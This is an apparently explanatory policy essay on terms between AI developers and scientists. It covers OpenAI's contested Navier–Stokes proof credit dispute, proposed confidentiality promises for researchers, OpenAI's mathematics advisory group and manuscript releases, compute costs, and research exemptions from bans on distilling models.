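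Public evidence does not show that OpenAI used Buckmaster's drafts, but the company admits that it began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about him and Alpöge. "We were curious if ours could do it too," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Even perfect protection of Buckmaster's prompts would not have prevented the effort. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas, because a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to reach the result first.

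The two sides also quarrelled over credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* reports that he also said he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic", and apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. OpenAI had a fair reason to be careful about showing Alpöge confidential methods, since he works for a competitor, but his employer has no bearing on whether he did the mathematics.

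Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may have had the most to lose. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on their ideas, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. They had already published their method, so no promise about customers' data would have protected them, and they depended on both teams to cite it properly. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that in August mathematicians had accused OpenAI of research misconduct for not crediting earlier work in ten previous results.

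### What scientists would need promised

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work, and whether the companies are competing with their own customers. The EU Code bans training on evaluators' work without permission, but Buckmaster was not testing a model for systemic risk. Scientists like him would need a separate agreement with terms such as these:

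- the developer does not train on the researcher's prompts, drafts or results, even after removing names;
- its staff read them only to investigate misuse or fix a fault, and it logs every viewing;
- the protection lasts for the whole project and does not depend on whether the researcher has a personal or an institutional account;
- if the developer publishes a competing result, it discloses when it started, what it told the model and what it knew about other people's unpublished work;
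- it cites earlier work and does not decide authorship by who employs someone;
- an independent person can inspect the logs and training records after a complaint.

The ban on using de-identified data matters because data stripped of Buckmaster's name would still contain his proof. The type of account could also matter. Live Science notes that OpenAI's enterprise agreements limit its use of customers' data, but that it is unclear whether Buckmaster had one.

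None of these terms would stop a developer from starting work on a problem in response to a rumour. A developer could not reasonably promise to avoid every field in which a customer works, since it has customers in all of them, but it could promise to coordinate publication. A researcher who is close to a result would deposit a dated draft with a university or learned society, and if the developer reached the same result within, say, three months, the two would publish together. The draft would have to contain most of the argument, because otherwise people would deposit speculative notes on every famous problem.

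OpenAI's offer to Buckmaster resembled this arrangement, but the company made it after finishing its proof, and the two sides disagree about the offer's conditions. They would have had much less to dispute if they had made an agreement in advance.

### OpenAI's offer to mathematicians

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI companies for putting speed before verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). Ten days later, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group of mathematicians and that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

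The group has nine members and support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the AI companies do not pay the members and that only ordinary confidentiality limits what they say in public. However, OpenAI prompted the group's formation and contacted some of its members, so it influenced the initial membership.

According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, the group's first request was for AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own models. OpenAI did not stop, and on 6 October it published 719 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model.

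OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The company published computer-checkable versions of many proofs, the number of problems the model had attempted and rough figures for computing. It also promised to fund workshops on major results and said it was working to release the model "responsibly". But it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only those ten came with the prompts.

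Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the training or the failure rate. He overstated his point about the failure rate, since OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly one in eleven. He was right that this figure doesn't explain how the model worked or whether its success would carry over to other subjects.

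On 26 October, OpenAI tried a different approach with three new discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that scientists still have to turn into understanding. It asked outside experts to be "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the results, and the experts advised a different release strategy for each discovery. This went further than in May, when, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to a single result and published their reactions.

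The shepherds are an improvement because someone who knows a field can tell its members which result to read first and where a proof is likely to be hard. But scientists still do much of the work that gives OpenAI's results their value. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the earlier release, which left the checking to mathematicians. The shepherds also learn of a result before their colleagues do, which gives them a head start on follow-up work. A learned society, rather than OpenAI, could choose the shepherds and rotate the job.

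Mathematicians would benefit more from using the model early than from seeing its results early. Someone stuck on page 60 of a proof could ask the model why it needed a certain step, or whether the argument still works under a weaker assumption. An independent group could give the model 100 problems of its own choosing and count how many it solves, which would answer part of Marcus's complaint. OpenAI might object that such tests would show competitors how good its next product is, but it had already shown them that by publishing 719 manuscripts.

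### Who pays for computing and staff

The cost of using a frontier model for science varies widely. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted in September, which Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million, or 6,500 times OpenAI's largest research grant. Buckmaster paid for his AI tools from his own research funds.

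The October results were far cheaper. Each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, including them raises the cost of each result about elevenfold, to between $1,100 and $11,000. A university department could afford that, but a doctoral student with a $1,000 grant might run out of money before the first success.

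The cost of research on models has a similar range. If a signatory admitted forty teams under Measure 3.5 and each used $1,000 of computing, the total would be $40,000. It would be $16 million if each used about $400,000, as METR's team did in its investigation at OpenAI. These figures use public prices, which probably exceed the developer's own costs unless capacity is so short that researchers displace paying customers. The Code requires free access but sets no standard beyond "adequate", so a signatory could reasonably ask a team to justify an unusually expensive experiment.

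Developers may struggle to find enough staff time to support many research teams. Staff have to vet applicants, set up a helpful-only version of the model, answer questions about it and read the findings before publication. Much of this work is the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is a greater burden for Mistral than for Google. Smaller signatories could share an office that vets applicants, or a public funder could pay for one. Public funding would also make researchers less dependent on the companies they study.

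OpenAI set out to give 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models and later doubled the number, so it can evidently afford a large programme when it wants one. Scientists who use ChatGPT every day may become paying customers and recommend it to their students, whereas a team that finds a flaw in the model brings the company bad publicity. Developers will therefore tend to pay more readily for research that uses their models than for research that studies the models themselves, which is a good reason for a regulator to insist on the latter.

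### Bans on building competing models

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. The ban gives them a contractual claim against a company that distils their models, but it can also hinder research. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model that discriminates by dialect passes the bias on to models distilled from it. The team has to train a small model on the larger one's answers, as a company copying the model would.

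Publishing data raises a similar problem. Other researchers need the dialect team's 50,000 replies to check its counts, and nobody could build a rival product from them. But if a team published 50,000 full chains of thought on difficult programming tasks, anyone could download them and train a model on them. In that case, a developer could reasonably ask the team to release only a sample and let other researchers examine the rest on a secure computer.

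A research exemption could allow a team to train models for a stated experiment and publish the results, as long as the team did not sell the models or release their weights without permission. The exemption would also need to define "competitor". Many academics who study closed models also help build open ones. If that work disqualified them, developers could turn away some of the people best able to find faults in their models.
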